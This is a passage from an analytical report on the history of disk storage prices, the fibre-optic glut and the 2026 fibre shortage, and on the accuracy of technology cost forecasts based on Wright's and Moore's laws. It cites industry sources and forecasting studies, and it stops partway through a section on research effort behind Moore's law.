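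Perpendicular recording eventually reached the thermal limit too, because smaller grains needed a more stable material to hold their data, and the head was too weak to magnetise it. The next remedy was to heat each spot with a laser during writing, which lets the head magnetise a material that is very stable once it cools. Early projections were that these drives would be on sale by 2009, but technical problems delayed the commercial launch until 2024, and density grew slowly in the meantime.

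### The slowdown after 2010

Byrne's note gives yearly rates of change for density and, from McCallum's series, for price. The fourth column below shows how fast the price would have fallen if a square inch of disk had always cost the same to make. Density growth of g a year would then cut the price by 1 − 1/(1 + g), so a doubling of density would halve the price.

| Period | Growth in density per year | Fall in price per year | Fall from density alone | Time for the price to halve |
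|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–1996 | 60% | 40% | 38% | 1.4 years |
| 1996–2003 | 100% | 51% | 50% | 1 year |
| 2003–2010 | 30% | 34% | 23% | 1.7 years |
| 2010–2014 | 10% | 13% | 9% | 5 years |

Rising density explains nearly all of the fall in price until 2003 and most of it afterwards. According to the abstract in Pelletier (2017), *Moore’s Law Realities for Recording Systems and Memory Storage Components*, Robert Fontana and Gary Decad of IBM also built their survey of storage trends around the link between density and cost per bit. When density growth slowed to 10% a year, cheaper manufacturing could not make up the difference.

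The slow pace continued after Byrne's data end. Backblaze's average cost fell from 3.3 cents per gigabyte in 2017 to 1.44 cents in November 2022. StorageNewsletter (2022) reports this as just over 9% a year, which is the total fall divided by the number of years. With compounding, as in the table, the fall is about 13% a year, the same as in 2010–2014. In a talk, the IBM researcher Lantz (2024) said that disk scaling "has stagnated".

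Few in the industry expected this. In 2005 the observation that disk density was growing faster than Moore's law was named Kryder's law, after Mark Kryder, the research chief of the disk maker Seagate. Density had risen 1,000-fold in 15 years, doubling every 18 months. In 2009 Kryder projected that if growth continued at about 40% a year, a small two-platter drive would hold 40 terabytes in 2020 and cost about $40, or a tenth of a cent per gigabyte. In 2022 Backblaze was still paying 14 times as much per gigabyte. Engineers at Fuji Electric, which makes disk coatings, were more cautious but still too optimistic. *Development of Perpendicular Magnetic Recording Media*, by Sakai, Takenoiri and Uwazumi, cited an expected growth rate of about 30% a year.

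Byrne's own price index shows a milder slowdown. It tracks the price per terabyte of complete storage systems with three or more disks, comparing identical products over time. It fell 30% a year from 2004 to 2009 and 22% a year from 2009 to 2014. The US producer price index for the same equipment fell less than 1% a year in the second period. Byrne attributes part of the gap to how official statisticians treat capacity, which typically grew 34% a year for a model already on the market. Buyers of large systems therefore did better than one would expect from the price of a single disk, but their gains slowed too.

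### The floods of 2011

In October 2011, floods in Thailand damaged a large part of the world's disk supply chain. Disk prices rose 63% in 2012, according to Byrne. Backblaze later reported that it had paid a record low of 4.4 cents per gigabyte in September 2011 and didn't see that price again for about two years. The company estimated its extra costs over those two years at $1 million (Backblaze, 2013).

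When prices returned to their old level, Backblaze was still paying twice what it would have paid if the earlier trend had continued. Its cost had fallen about 30% a year between 2009 and September 2011, and two more years at that rate would have brought it to 2.2 cents. Part of the gap between the actual price and the trend would have opened without the floods, because density growth had already slowed by 2010. The floods caused the spike, but slower density growth explains most of the weaker price declines that followed.

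The spike affected buyers of complete storage systems less than buyers of disks. Byrne's index for complete systems fell 20% in 2012, even though disk prices rose that year. Disks are only part of the cost of such a system, which probably limited the effect.

### Disk and flash prices in 2026

*The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that disk and flash drives had both doubled in price by September 2026 because AI data centres needed so much storage. If disks cost about as much just before the rise as Backblaze paid in 2022, doubling would put them near 3 cents per gigabyte, roughly the price of 2015 to 2017.

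Disk makers gave data centres priority, and ordinary disks ran short. By June, contract prices had risen for five quarters in a row, and the increases were getting larger, according to TechNews' *AI 加持、通用型缺貨 HDD 價格連 5 季上漲、漲幅擴大* (2026). *AI infrastructure fuels rising cloud storage demand across data centres* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Seagate was sending 90% of its capacity to business customers, some of whom were already trying to secure disks for 2029.

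In November, Loynds (2026) reported in *Hard Drive Prices Have More Than Doubled* that disruption at helium plants in the Middle East threatened to push disk prices up further. Helium had helped manufacturers fit more platters into a drive, and now they could run out of it.

Flash prices rose for about 18 months. AI models use fast flash drives to search large databases and to store intermediate results from long conversations so they don't have to be recomputed. IT之家's *TrendForce数据：五大上市NAND闪存制造商2026Q3相关营收环比增长25.2%* (2026) cites figures from the research firm TrendForce showing that the five largest listed flash makers took in $86 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 25% more than in the previous quarter. Kioxia's revenue grew 40%, mainly because it raised its prices.

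The market then turned within weeks. At the start of October, TrendForce expected contract prices for flash to rise another 15–20% in the fourth quarter (Evertiq, *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens*, 2026). A month later, suppliers were saying that prices could go no higher (Han, *NAND prices face pressure as end demand freezes in 4Q26*, 2026). By 19 November, prices had dropped 20% in two weeks (TechSpot, *NAND flash prices fell 20% in the last two weeks*, 2026), though these were probably prices for immediate delivery, which move before contract prices do. By December, TrendForce expected average selling prices to rise only slightly for the quarter.

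TrendForce now forecasts a surplus of flash memory in 2027, with contract prices falling from the first quarter. Chinese cloud companies have cut their flash drive orders by more than American companies are increasing theirs, according to Evertiq's *NAND flash prices set to fall in 2027* (2026). Half of the 2027 supply is already under long-term contract, so prices should fall more slowly for buyers who signed when they were high.

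This reversal casts doubt on a forecast that TrendForce made in August. *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) predicted that flash and DRAM together would rise from 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 to 68% in 2027, while total spending grew 50%. Those figures imply that the companies would spend about 9% less on everything else, including processors and buildings, so they have good reason to resist paying that much for flash and DRAM.

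The shortage of flash is easing mainly because demand has fallen. Consumers bought fewer devices at the higher prices, and some cloud companies cut their orders. Flash makers had shown little willingness to build more capacity. Demand can fall much faster than a factory can open, but the drop adds nothing to the supply if AI companies start buying again.

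## How did bandwidth become plentiful?

Network bandwidth had two bottlenecks. Long-distance capacity, between cities and continents, went from scarce to overabundant within about five years around 2000. Engineers had learned to send many signals through one fibre just as investors were paying for far more cable than anyone could use. The last stretch, from the nearest exchange to a home or office, improved much more slowly because upgrading it often meant digging up streets.

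### Many colours of light in one fibre

An optical fibre is a thread of glass that carries data as pulses of laser light. The light fades with distance, so a long cable needs repeaters along the way to restore it. On TAT-8, the first transatlantic fibre cable, the repeaters turned the light into an electrical signal, cleaned it up and sent it on with another laser. In 1988, TAT-8 could carry 280 megabits per second on each of two pairs of fibres (Rigby, 2014, *Three decades of innovation*). Phone calls soon filled the cable. Its repeaters were built for one signal at one speed, so adding capacity meant laying another cable.

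Optical amplifiers removed this obstacle. In 1986 David Payne's team at the University of Southampton showed that fibre containing the metal erbium can amplify light directly. A separate laser feeds energy to the erbium atoms, and the passing signal makes them release that energy as more light of the same colour. Three years later a group at AT&T Bell Labs showed that one amplifier could boost several colours at once without mixing up their signals.

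Each colour, or wavelength, can then carry its own stream of data. Engineers call this wavelength-division multiplexing, and its arithmetic is simple:

capacity of a fibre = number of wavelengths × data rate of each

AT&T bought systems with four wavelengths in late 1995, according to Lightwave's *WDM technology enriches sales, networks, and investments*. *SuperComm 96 sparks lively interest in dense WDM*, also in Lightwave, reports that by mid-1996 the start-up Ciena was describing a system with 40 wavelengths of 2.5 gigabits per second each, or 100 gigabits per second in total. A network company could now multiply the capacity of a suitable cable by changing the equipment attached to it.

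Later gains came from putting more data on each wavelength. Older receivers detected only the light's brightness. Coherent systems, which the Canadian company Nortel introduced in 2008, also encode data in the timing of the light wave and the direction in which it vibrates. A chip in the receiver corrects the distortion from the glass. Rigby reports that these systems carried 40 gigabits per second on each wavelength, even over old fibres that engineers had considered unfit for 10.

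The MAREA cable between the United States and Spain was designed for 20 terabits (20,000 gigabits) per second on each fibre pair. New equipment at its ends raised that to 28 terabits in a trial, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Infinera reaches record 30Tbps speeds MAREA trans-Atlantic submarine cable*. OFC, an annual conference on optical communications, announced a 2026 experiment that sent over 100 terabits per second through one fibre across 2,000 kilometres. *World Record* (2026), from the Japanese research institute NICT, reports 450 terabits per second over fibre already installed in London.

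| Year | System | Gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | TAT-8, per fibre pair | 0.28 |
| 1996 | Ciena's 40-wavelength system | 100 |
| 2003 | Land systems with 80 wavelengths of 10 gigabits | 800 |
| 2018 | MAREA as designed, per fibre pair | 20,000 |
| 2026 | Experiment over 2,000 km | more than 100,000 |
| 2026 | Experiment across London | 450,000 |

Between TAT-8 and MAREA, the capacity of a transatlantic fibre pair rose about 70,000-fold in 30 years, or 45% a year.

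### The boom of 1996 to 2001

The companies that laid fibre in the late 1990s believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* (2003) traces the claim to a February 1997 press release from WorldCom, which owned the large network operator UUNet, and to an April 1998 US Department of Commerce report that relied partly on WorldCom's data. UUNet's executives were mostly talking about the capacity of their own network, but the press and investors thought they meant traffic on the whole internet.

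In *Growth of the Internet*, the AT&T researchers Coffman and Odlyzko (2001) found that traffic had grown much more slowly. By their estimate, the main US networks carried 16 terabytes in December 1994, about 1,500 in December 1996 and between 20,000 and 35,000 in December 2000. Traffic grew as fast as the legend claimed only in the first two years, when the web first spread. It then roughly doubled each year, growing 13- to 23-fold over the four years to 2000, whereas doubling every 100 days would have meant about 25,000-fold growth.

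Anyone could have checked the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. At that rate, starting from the end of 1994, each of 150 million American users would have been receiving 5 megabits per second day and night by the end of 2000. Most of them had modems that could receive at most 0.028 megabits per second.

Odlyzko's *off-topic*, a 2010 summary of what network engineers had told him, found that experienced engineers at large companies no longer believed the claim by the late 1990s. They kept quiet partly out of loyalty to colleagues and partly because nobody looked hard at expansion plans if the internet was growing so fast. At AT&T, staff had been telling customers that traffic was growing tenfold a year, and some seemed disappointed to learn that it was only doubling.

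New capacity also didn't fill up as soon as it opened, though many people assumed it did. When the British academic network JANET doubled its transatlantic link in May 1998, it announced that usage had risen quickly. Coffman and Odlyzko found from the daily records that traffic had risen by less than a third.

The sums quoted for the boom vary widely because they measure different things. Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*, from June 2001, reports that companies spent $35 billion in two years to lay 100 million miles of fibre, a length that counts each strand in a cable separately. An analyst told PBS, in *Rough Crossing for Global Crossing*, that $500 billion had flowed into the telecom business between 1997 and 1999. According to testimony to the House Financial Services Committee in March 2002, telecom companies had raised over $2 trillion from banks and bondholders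 since 1996.

Later accounts combine these figures. ISE Magazine's *The Perils of Irrational Exuberance* suggests that companies may have spent as much as $2 trillion building 80 to 90 million miles of fibre. That would be more than $20,000 per mile of a single strand, while the Deseret News figures work out at $350. Most of the $2 trillion must have gone on other things, such as mobile networks, equipment and takeovers.

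Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, the length of long-distance fibre in the United States grew about fivefold, and multiplexing allowed each fibre to carry up to 100 times as much data. So potential capacity grew about 500-fold, while demand across all long-distance networks grew about fourfold.

Global Crossing, which laid a private cable across the Atlantic, correctly assumed that traffic would double each year, but it still failed. Odlyzko (2023), in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, blames its failure mainly on the mistaken assumption that competitors would struggle to get undersea fibre, cable ships and permits. Competitors got all three and laid several rival cables.

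### How much of the fibre was dark?

Dark fibre is cable that has been laid but carries no traffic. Estimates of how much of the network was in use after the crash range from 1% to 35%, largely because people counted different things.

| Estimate | What it measures | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Average use of available US capacity | Merrill Lynch, March 2001 |
| 35% | Share of US carriers' fibre that was lit | The same Merrill Lynch study |
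| 5% | Share of fibre in the ground that was active | Press reports, 2001 |
| 10% | Share of fibres carrying any traffic | TeleGeography, around 2003 |
| 1% | Share of potential wavelengths in use | Follows from TeleGeography's figures |

The last row combines two estimates in Laser Focus World. TeleGeography, a research firm, thought that a tenth of fibres were lit and that the lit fibres were using a tenth of their possible wavelengths.

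The bank's 3% became the most famous number, usually cited as evidence that 97% of the network was useless. Its analysts objected to this reading in Lightwave's *Up and down with the analysts* (2001). The figure was an average over day and night and did not account for the capacity that carriers keep free in case a cable breaks. Normal average use between 1985 and 1990 had been only about 15%. By that standard the network was five times too big, an excess that traffic doubling every year would fill in a little over two years. The origin of the 5% is less clear. Hardy suspects in *Is too much fiber not enough?* (2002) that people accepted it because it sounded so similar to the 3%.

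Carriers also left fibre dark on purpose. Compound Semiconductor's *Debate rages over fiber glut* explains that digging the trench is most of the cost of a cable, so companies put in as much fibre as they can while the trench is open. Some cables held 432 strands. The lasers and receivers are expensive, but a carrier can add them as traffic grows. A high share of dark fibre was therefore partly good planning. The bankruptcies are better evidence of overbuilding, since the bankrupt companies had borrowed against revenue that never came.

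More than 60 telecom companies went bankrupt, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. *Is glut killing fiber-optic firms?*, in Deseret News, reports that Corning, the largest maker of fibre, laid off 12,000 workers and that the component maker JDS Uniphase lost $56 billion in a year. The price of bandwidth fell 60% in 2001, according to a Wall Street Journal figure cited by the Dutch magazine Computable. Caslon, an Australian consultancy, cites an OECD estimate that between 2000 and 2004 US companies sold international networks once worth over $30 billion to foreign buyers for $4 billion.

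### Did the glut give later users cheap bandwidth?

In the popular account, investors lost their money but the fibre stayed in the ground, and a decade later it carried video and cloud computing cheaply. TechFinitive's *The infrastructure nobody wanted is the infrastructure everyone uses* gives this account, using the example of Level 3, a network company that bought failed competitors' capacity at low prices and was itself sold for $34 billion in 2017.

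The history of the North Atlantic cables fits this account well. TeleGeography (2024) lists no cables entering service on that route between 2003 and 2015. During those twelve years, traffic between Europe and North America ran mostly on cables from the boom. These had enough capacity because only 2.7 of a possible 12.3 terabits per second were lit in early 2003, and because new equipment kept raising the maximum. TAT-14, for example, opened in 2001 with a capacity of 0.64 terabits per second, and its design capacity eventually reached 9.38.

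The evidence is weaker on land. Odlyzko wrote in 2023 that, from what people in the industry had told him, much of the fibre laid around 2000 was never lit because better fibre came on the market. Some carriers did later use their empty conduits. They had often buried four and pulled fibre through only one, so they could run newer cable through the others without digging. He presented this as an impression and asked for data, even from a single large carrier.

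The engineers who answered in the same discussion disagreed. One knew of a large city that was abandoning its old fibre to make room for better fibre. Another said that the vast majority of long-distance fibre from the period was a standard type that should still be usable. They may both be right, since some carriers had bought special fibres designed for the equipment of the late 1990s. In 2002 an executive at the fibre maker OFS Fitel, quoted by Hardy, already expected faster equipment to make some of these useless. The standard type has aged better, and coherent receivers extended the useful life of older fibre.

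The fibre glut helped later users, mainly because the routes, pipes and ordinary fibre stayed useful for decades. But the electronics that send light through the fibre had to be bought again several times, and much of the fall in the cost of sending data came from those later generations of equipment. An AI overbuild would leave fewer long-lasting assets, because chips age much faster than pipes or fibre.

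### The last stretch to the home

While fibre between cities lay idle, most households still used a telephone modem. At 28 kilobits per second, a 4-megabyte song took 19 minutes to download, no matter how much long-distance capacity was free. Odlyzko concluded in *Internet growth myths* that with so much spare fibre, the "last mile", the connection to each customer, would now be the bottleneck.

Nielsen's law is a rule of thumb that a user's connection speed grows 50% a year. The web-design expert Jakob Nielsen based it on his own connections between 1984 and 1998. At that rate, speed doubles every 1.7 years and rises 58-fold in a decade, which would cut the song's download time to 20 seconds.

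But the speeds available to the best-connected users can take many years to reach everyone else. About 13 million American homes had broadband around 2002, according to the commentary *EXCESS HAUNTS INTERNET SECTOR*, far fewer than the network builders of the 1990s had expected. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of US adults with broadband at home rose from 3% in 2000 to 47% in 2007 and 70% in 2013. Most early connections ran over existing telephone or television cables. Fibre to the home took longer. By 2014 it was available to about 200 million households, Rigby reports, or one in ten worldwide.

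Cost explains much of the delay in bringing fibre to homes. Millions of customers share the cost of a trench between two cities, but a trench down a residential street serves a few dozen, and some of them won't subscribe. When British Telecom experimented with fibre to homes in the 1980s, the technology worked, but installation was expensive and nobody knew how many people would pay. Engineers brought the cost down by splitting the light from one transmitter among up to 32 homes, cutting narrower trenches and blowing fibre through small tubes.

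Even where digging a trench is cheap, a company needs permission to do it, often from a different authority in each town. The local telephone company had a large advantage because its wires already reached every house. It also had little reason to hurry, since a new entrant would have to dig its own trenches or rent those wires. Engineers told Odlyzko that local phone companies were slow to supply even the connections that internet providers ordered. The US Telecommunications Act of 1996 was meant to bring in competition, but according to *'OFF-THE-SCALE' FIBER GLUT ROCKS TELECOM INDUSTRY*, six years later it had produced too much fibre between cities and too few fast local links.

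Differences between countries suggest that policy and company strategy mattered as much as technology. In 2001 the Japanese operator NTT committed to bringing fibre within reach of almost every household by 2010. Verizon began its fibre programme in the United States in 2004. By 2014 fibre was available almost everywhere in Japan, Lithuania and the United Arab Emirates, while companies elsewhere were still arguing about whether it would be profitable.

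### Forecasts that the internet would run out of room

In December 1995 Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of the Ethernet networking standard, predicted in the trade paper InfoWorld that the internet would collapse in 1996. It did not, and in 1997 he put the column in a blender and ate it in front of a conference audience. Traffic grew about 100-fold in 1995 and 1996, and carriers met the demand by buying their first multiplexing systems. Metcalfe was partly right that supply could fall short. Engineers told Odlyzko that growth slowed in a number of places in 1997 because equipment makers and local phone companies could not keep up.

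In 2002, in the middle of the glut, the Telecommunications Industry Association, which represented equipment makers, warned that the United States would run short of bandwidth by 2003 and that some callers would get no dial tone. According to Hardy, OFS Fitel made a similar forecast by assuming that peak traffic was ten times the average. Average use of US capacity was 10.7%, so networks would need 107% of their capacity at busy times. Merrill Lynch thought that peaks were only five or six times the average, which gives about 60%. eWeek's *Study* reports a consultancy's finding that 63% of major routes were "at or near capacity", which meant they were running at 70%.

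The predicted shortage never came. Demand for new capacity fell short of forecasts, although traffic grew 85% in 2002 by one estimate in Laser Focus World, and carriers had plenty of unused wavelengths to light. OFS Fitel sold fibre, so it had an interest in predicting a shortage.

In January 2007 Bret Swanson, a technology commentator, warned in The Wall Street Journal of an "exaflood" of online video, measured in exabytes (billions of gigabytes). Later that year the consultancy Nemertes Research forecast that demand could exceed the capacity of access lines by about 2010. Video did come to dominate the internet, but traffic grew by roughly half each year, more slowly than in the 1990s. Supply also rose faster than Swanson and Nemertes had expected, as coherent transmission arrived in 2008 and cable and phone companies kept upgrading their lines.

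The optical "capacity crunch" of about 2015 was a more serious argument because it rested on physics. Li, in *Terabit-per-Second Fiber Optical Communication Becomes Practical*, gives the formula, which Claude Shannon derived for any communication channel:

capacity = W × log₂(1 + S/N)

W is the width of the spectrum in hertz, and S/N is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. If the signal is 1,000 times as strong as the noise, each hertz can carry about 10 bits per second. Doubling the signal's strength raises this only to 11, and strong light also distorts itself in glass. Capacity doubles when the spectrum is twice as wide and S/N stays the same.

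Estimates of how much data one ordinary fibre could carry depended on how much spectrum people expected to use. *Actuality and Future of Optical Systems* (2009) assumed a limit of 50 terabits per second. *Space Division Multiplexing in Optical Fibres* (2013) put the limit at about 100, based on 10 bits per hertz across the two bands that erbium amplifiers can boost. At the time, laboratory records had been rising tenfold every four years and were approaching the limit.

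*Why compensating fibre nonlinearity will never meet capacity demands* (2015) argued that neither more power nor better correction of distortion would help much, but that using 50 terahertz of spectrum could allow 1,000 terabits per second with about 10 milliwatts of light. The London experiment of 2026 took this approach, using 42.4 terahertz to carry 450 terabits per second. That is 10.6 bits per second per hertz, almost exactly what the 2013 estimate assumed. The limit per hertz has held, and engineers got past the limit on total capacity by using more spectrum, much as disk designers got around a limit set by heat by changing the shape of the bit.

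Supply rose in this case too, partly because carriers that fill a fibre can light another at about the same cost as the last. This avoids a shortage but doesn't make each bit cheaper. *Next-generation optical networks to sustain connectivity of the future* (2024) still treats the capacity crunch as an open problem and presents extra bands of spectrum as the most practical remedy for now.

### The delay that stayed

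Latency is how long the first bit of data takes to arrive. Investment has not removed it over long distances, because light travels through glass at about 200,000 kilometres per second. The MAREA cable is 6,640 kilometres long, so a signal needs at least 33 milliseconds to cross it and 66 to go there and back. A cable of the same length had the same minimum in 1988.

More bandwidth can remove the other part of the delay, the time data spends queueing. Odlyzko argued in *Internet growth* that people buy fast links and leave them mostly idle because they want quick responses. But a program that has to exchange ten messages in sequence across the Atlantic still waits two-thirds of a second, even on an empty cable.

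Companies get round this by keeping copies of popular files near their users and by writing software that needs fewer exchanges. Hollow-core fibres could also help, since light travels about 50% faster in air than in glass, but the crossing would still take 22 milliseconds. That delay is a durable limit in this report's terms, but moving data closer to users made the internet useful despite it.

### The fibre shortage of 2026

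Twenty-five years after the glut, fibre is scarce again. TrendForce estimates that the world needs 577 million kilometres of fibre in 2026 and that supply will fall 180 million kilometres short (蘇, 2026, *AI引爆光纖荒！供應吃緊至2028年 電信商長約搶貨*). Factories are running at 92% of capacity, and stocks have fallen from four months of supply in 2024 to one month. TrendForce puts the yearly price increase at about 2.8 times for the fibre that links data centres and at more than five times for the bendable kind used inside them.

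Old dark fibre probably doesn't help much, because much of the new demand is for fibre inside data centres or to connect sites far from the old routes. Data centres account for 18–20% of fibre demand this year, and TrendForce expects 30–35% in 2027.

Equipment is also in short supply. EconoTimes' *RETN Says AI Demand Pushed Optical Networking Prices Up About 50%* (2026) reports a warning from the network operator RETN that typical delivery times have grown from about three months to 12 to 15 months. According to IT之家, RETN also admits that some operators worsened their own situation by delaying upgrades to save money.

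More factories would end this shortage, so it isn't a durable limit. The slow step is making preforms, the thick glass rods that manufacturers heat and draw into fibre. Adding preform capacity takes 18 to 24 months, which is one reason TrendForce expects supply to stay tight until at least 2028. Large buyers are signing long contracts in the meantime. Verizon has arranged to buy 129 million kilometres of fibre from Corning between 2027 and 2032, and Blackman (2026), in *AT&T shores up $3bn fiber supplies with Corning*, reports a similar AT&T deal worth over $3 billion.

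TrendForce considers this shortage different from earlier telecom cycles because demand from AI data centres keeps growing. Fibre makers were told much the same about internet demand in 1999. According to DIGITIMES's *AI computing demand lifts fiber prices and volume* (2026), Chinese manufacturers are already expanding, and companies from other industries are entering the business, as Global Crossing's rivals once did. After Corning gave a weaker outlook, a July headline from 第一财经, on the page of *机构：预估2026年全球光纤供需缺口将达1.8亿芯公里* (2026), suggested that the turning point could come early.

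## How well do past price falls predict future ones?

Processors, disks and fibre all became far cheaper, and many investors infer that AI compute will too. Records of more than 60 technologies partly support this inference. Once a technology's unit cost has fallen for years, it usually keeps falling, and forecasters can estimate how wrong their projections are likely to be. But these records do not show when supply will catch up with demand.

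### The argument from history

Written out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Processor speed, storage and bandwidth each once held computing back.
2. Each stopped being the main constraint, because scarcity rewarded anyone who added supply or found a way to do without it.
3. AI chips, memory and electricity are scarce now, and relieving the scarcity is very profitable.
4. Nothing about these inputs prevents the same response from working again.
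5. So the scarcity of AI compute will pass.

People who make the argument often leave out the fourth step, although the conclusion depends on it.

Madrona gives one of the fullest versions of this argument, citing oil refining in the 19th century, bandwidth in the 1990s and cloud computing in the 2010s as precedents. In each case, a scarce resource became plentiful and profits moved to the companies that used it. IP Carrier (2026), a telecommunications blog, has a similar list in a table. Its examples are central power grids ending the scarcity of electricity, cheap clones ending that of personal computers, and overbuilt fibre ending that of bandwidth. The last row, in which new cloud companies and smaller models end the scarcity of AI compute, is a forecast, but it is presented in the same way as the historical rows.

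TeamDay's *Marc Andreessen* quotes Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, as saying that throughout the chip industry's history "shortages become gluts", and that AI chips will be cheap and plentiful in five years. But in April 2026 he predicted three to four more years of chronic shortage, according to Rosa Del Mar's *Compute Scarcity, Throttling, And The Economics Of Capacity* (2026), a summary of a podcast interview.

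The analyst Jay Goldberg also argues from the chip industry's record. In a September 2026 podcast debate, reported by the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn in *AI瓶颈大辩论*, he said that people claim in every upswing that this time is different, and that every upswing has ended in severe overcapacity. Ben Bajarin, whose wafer cost estimates appear above, answered that investors overbuilt railways, canals and mobile networks because they could build quickly, whereas the slow construction of chip factories and data centres now holds investment back.

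Apollo (2026), an investment firm, objects that earlier shortages usually had a single chokepoint, while today's constraints appear in many layers of the supply chain. This is a good reason to expect a longer shortage. If four inputs each had an independent 80% chance of becoming plentiful by a certain date, the chance that all four would be plentiful by then would be only 41%. But each input could still become plentiful later, so this is not a reason to expect a permanent shortage.

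Other critics reject the comparison with fibre. Alderson, in *Are we really repeating the telecoms crash with AI datacenters?*, concludes that the fundamentals look completely different, and notes that customers were using only 2.7% of the fibre by 2002. A podcast host in a transcript on StationLM says "this time there are no dark GPUs" (graphics chips that nobody uses). If AI does differ from fibre in this way, it weakens Madrona's case, which is that bandwidth became cheap because bankrupt companies left idle fibre behind. If AI companies use every chip they buy, there is no idle stock to buy cheaply.

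The computer scientist Tim Dettmers raises a more basic objection in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, arguing that discussions of future AI neglect the physical reality of computation. Dan Fu replied in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) that AI developers greatly underuse the chips they already have, and that designing software and hardware together could bring another tenfold improvement. Fu works for a company that sells AI computing, and Madrona and a16z invest in companies that would benefit from cheap compute. These interests are a reason to look at data that investors did not select, though they do not prove the claims wrong.

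### Wright's law

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the cost of aeroplanes fell by a regular proportion as factories built more of them. Wright's law, or the experience curve, puts this as

cost = a × (cumulative output)^−b

Cumulative output is everything the industry has ever made, a is the cost of the first unit, and b measures how fast cost falls. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by 2^−b, so

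learning rate = 1 − 2^−b

*From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of space launches, finds that b is 0.34 for the cost of putting a kilogram into space. Since 2^−0.34 is 0.79, each doubling of the total payload ever launched cuts that cost by 21%. If a kilogram costs $10,000 to launch when the industry has launched 1,000 tonnes, it would cost $7,900 at 2,000 tonnes, $6,240 at 4,000 and $4,930 at 8,000.

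If yearly output stays the same, each doubling takes longer than the last. An industry launching 1,000 tonnes a year would need one year for the first of these doublings, two for the second and four for the third. Costs keep falling at a steady yearly rate only if output keeps growing. If cumulative output grows 40% a year, it doubles about every two years, and with b at 0.34 the cost falls 11% a year. If that growth slows to 10%, the cost falls only 3% a year.

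Researchers often use "Moore's law" broadly to describe any cost that falls by a fixed percentage each year. The economist Devendra Sahal pointed out that Wright's law produces the same pattern when output grows exponentially.

A close fit does not prove that making more units causes the cost to fall, because falling costs also increase sales and so raise output. A government that subsidised production would be relying on higher output to lower costs, and a curve that combines both effects could exaggerate what the subsidy would achieve.

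### How forecasts from past prices turned out

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested such laws on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy. They had 10 to 39 years of cost and production figures for each technology. They fitted each law to the data up to some past date, then compared its forecasts with what happened next.

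Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Their forecasts were similar because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. A formula for economies of scale, based only on each year's output, was less accurate over short periods. A formula that combined Wright's and Moore's laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison.

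Errors were larger for forecasts made further ahead. On a logarithmic scale, where predicting double the actual price counts as the same error as predicting half of it, the square root of the error grew by about 0.025 for each additional year, so the error itself grew faster and faster. From data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues projected that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The likely error grows from a factor of two after 11 years to a factor of about five after 21.

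Nagy and colleagues also found that forecast accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. The accuracy of a forecast for AI compute therefore depends less on the choice between Wright's formula and Moore's than on whether chips, memory and power plants behave like the technologies that were easy to predict.

Switching between Moore's law and Wright's law offers little protection against a bad forecast. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that the two laws usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts.

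Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, estimated how far a forecast is likely to miss. In their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by an average trend plus a random shock. Shocks last, so a bad year moves the starting point for all later years. If a forecaster measures the trend over m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the average squared error is

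(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

in units of the technology's own yearly variance. The τ in the brackets comes from shocks that pile up after the forecast. The τ²/m comes from having measured the trend wrongly, and it dominates over long horizons. With 16 years of data and a ten-year horizon, the formula gives 15/13 × (10 + 100/16), or about 18.8. The square root is 4.3, so the typical miss is 4.3 times the size of an ordinary yearly shock.

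Applying this to the trends and shocks that Farmer and Lafond measured gives the following ten-year forecasts.

| Technology | Average fall in cost per year | Expected fall over ten years | Typical error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disks | 44% | 330-fold | factor of 4 |
| Transistors | 39% | 150-fold | factor of 3 |
| DRAM | 36% | 90-fold | factor of 5 |
| Solar modules | 10% | 2.7-fold | factor of 2 |
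| Milk in the United States | 2% | 1.2-fold | factor of 1.1 |

For DRAM, the typical range is a 17-fold to 470-fold fall in price. Even a 17-fold fall is large, but a company that budgeted for the middle of the range could find memory costing five times as much as planned. Technologies that improve faster are also less predictable, and Farmer and Lafond know of no firm explanation for this.

The formula somewhat understates forecast errors. When Farmer and Lafond checked it against thousands of forecasts for past years, the squared errors were about twice as large as it implied, because a year of unusually fast or slow progress tends to be followed by another. Under their fuller formula, which accounts for this, the typical error for DRAM rises to a factor of about nine. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, progress also tended to be slower than predicted, though few of their data series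 were long enough to test this well.

Hard disks show how badly such a forecast can fail. If storage prices had kept falling 44% a year, they would have dropped about 1,000-fold between 2010 and 2022, but they dropped only about sevenfold, as shown earlier. A forecast based on the old trend would have been wrong by a factor of more than 100. Under the fuller formula, the typical error over that period is a factor of about eight, so such a large miss would have been unlikely. The model assumes that the trend stays the same, but it changed when growth in disk density slowed.

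A trend can change because the technology is following an S-curve, in which growth slows as the technology matures. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* notes that S-curves also fit the history of transistors. The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like exponential growth, so a forecaster cannot tell from early data which of the two a technology is following.

### The work behind Moore's law

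Transistor density did not double on schedule by itself. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that keeping up the doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They treat the growth rate of a technology as a product:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

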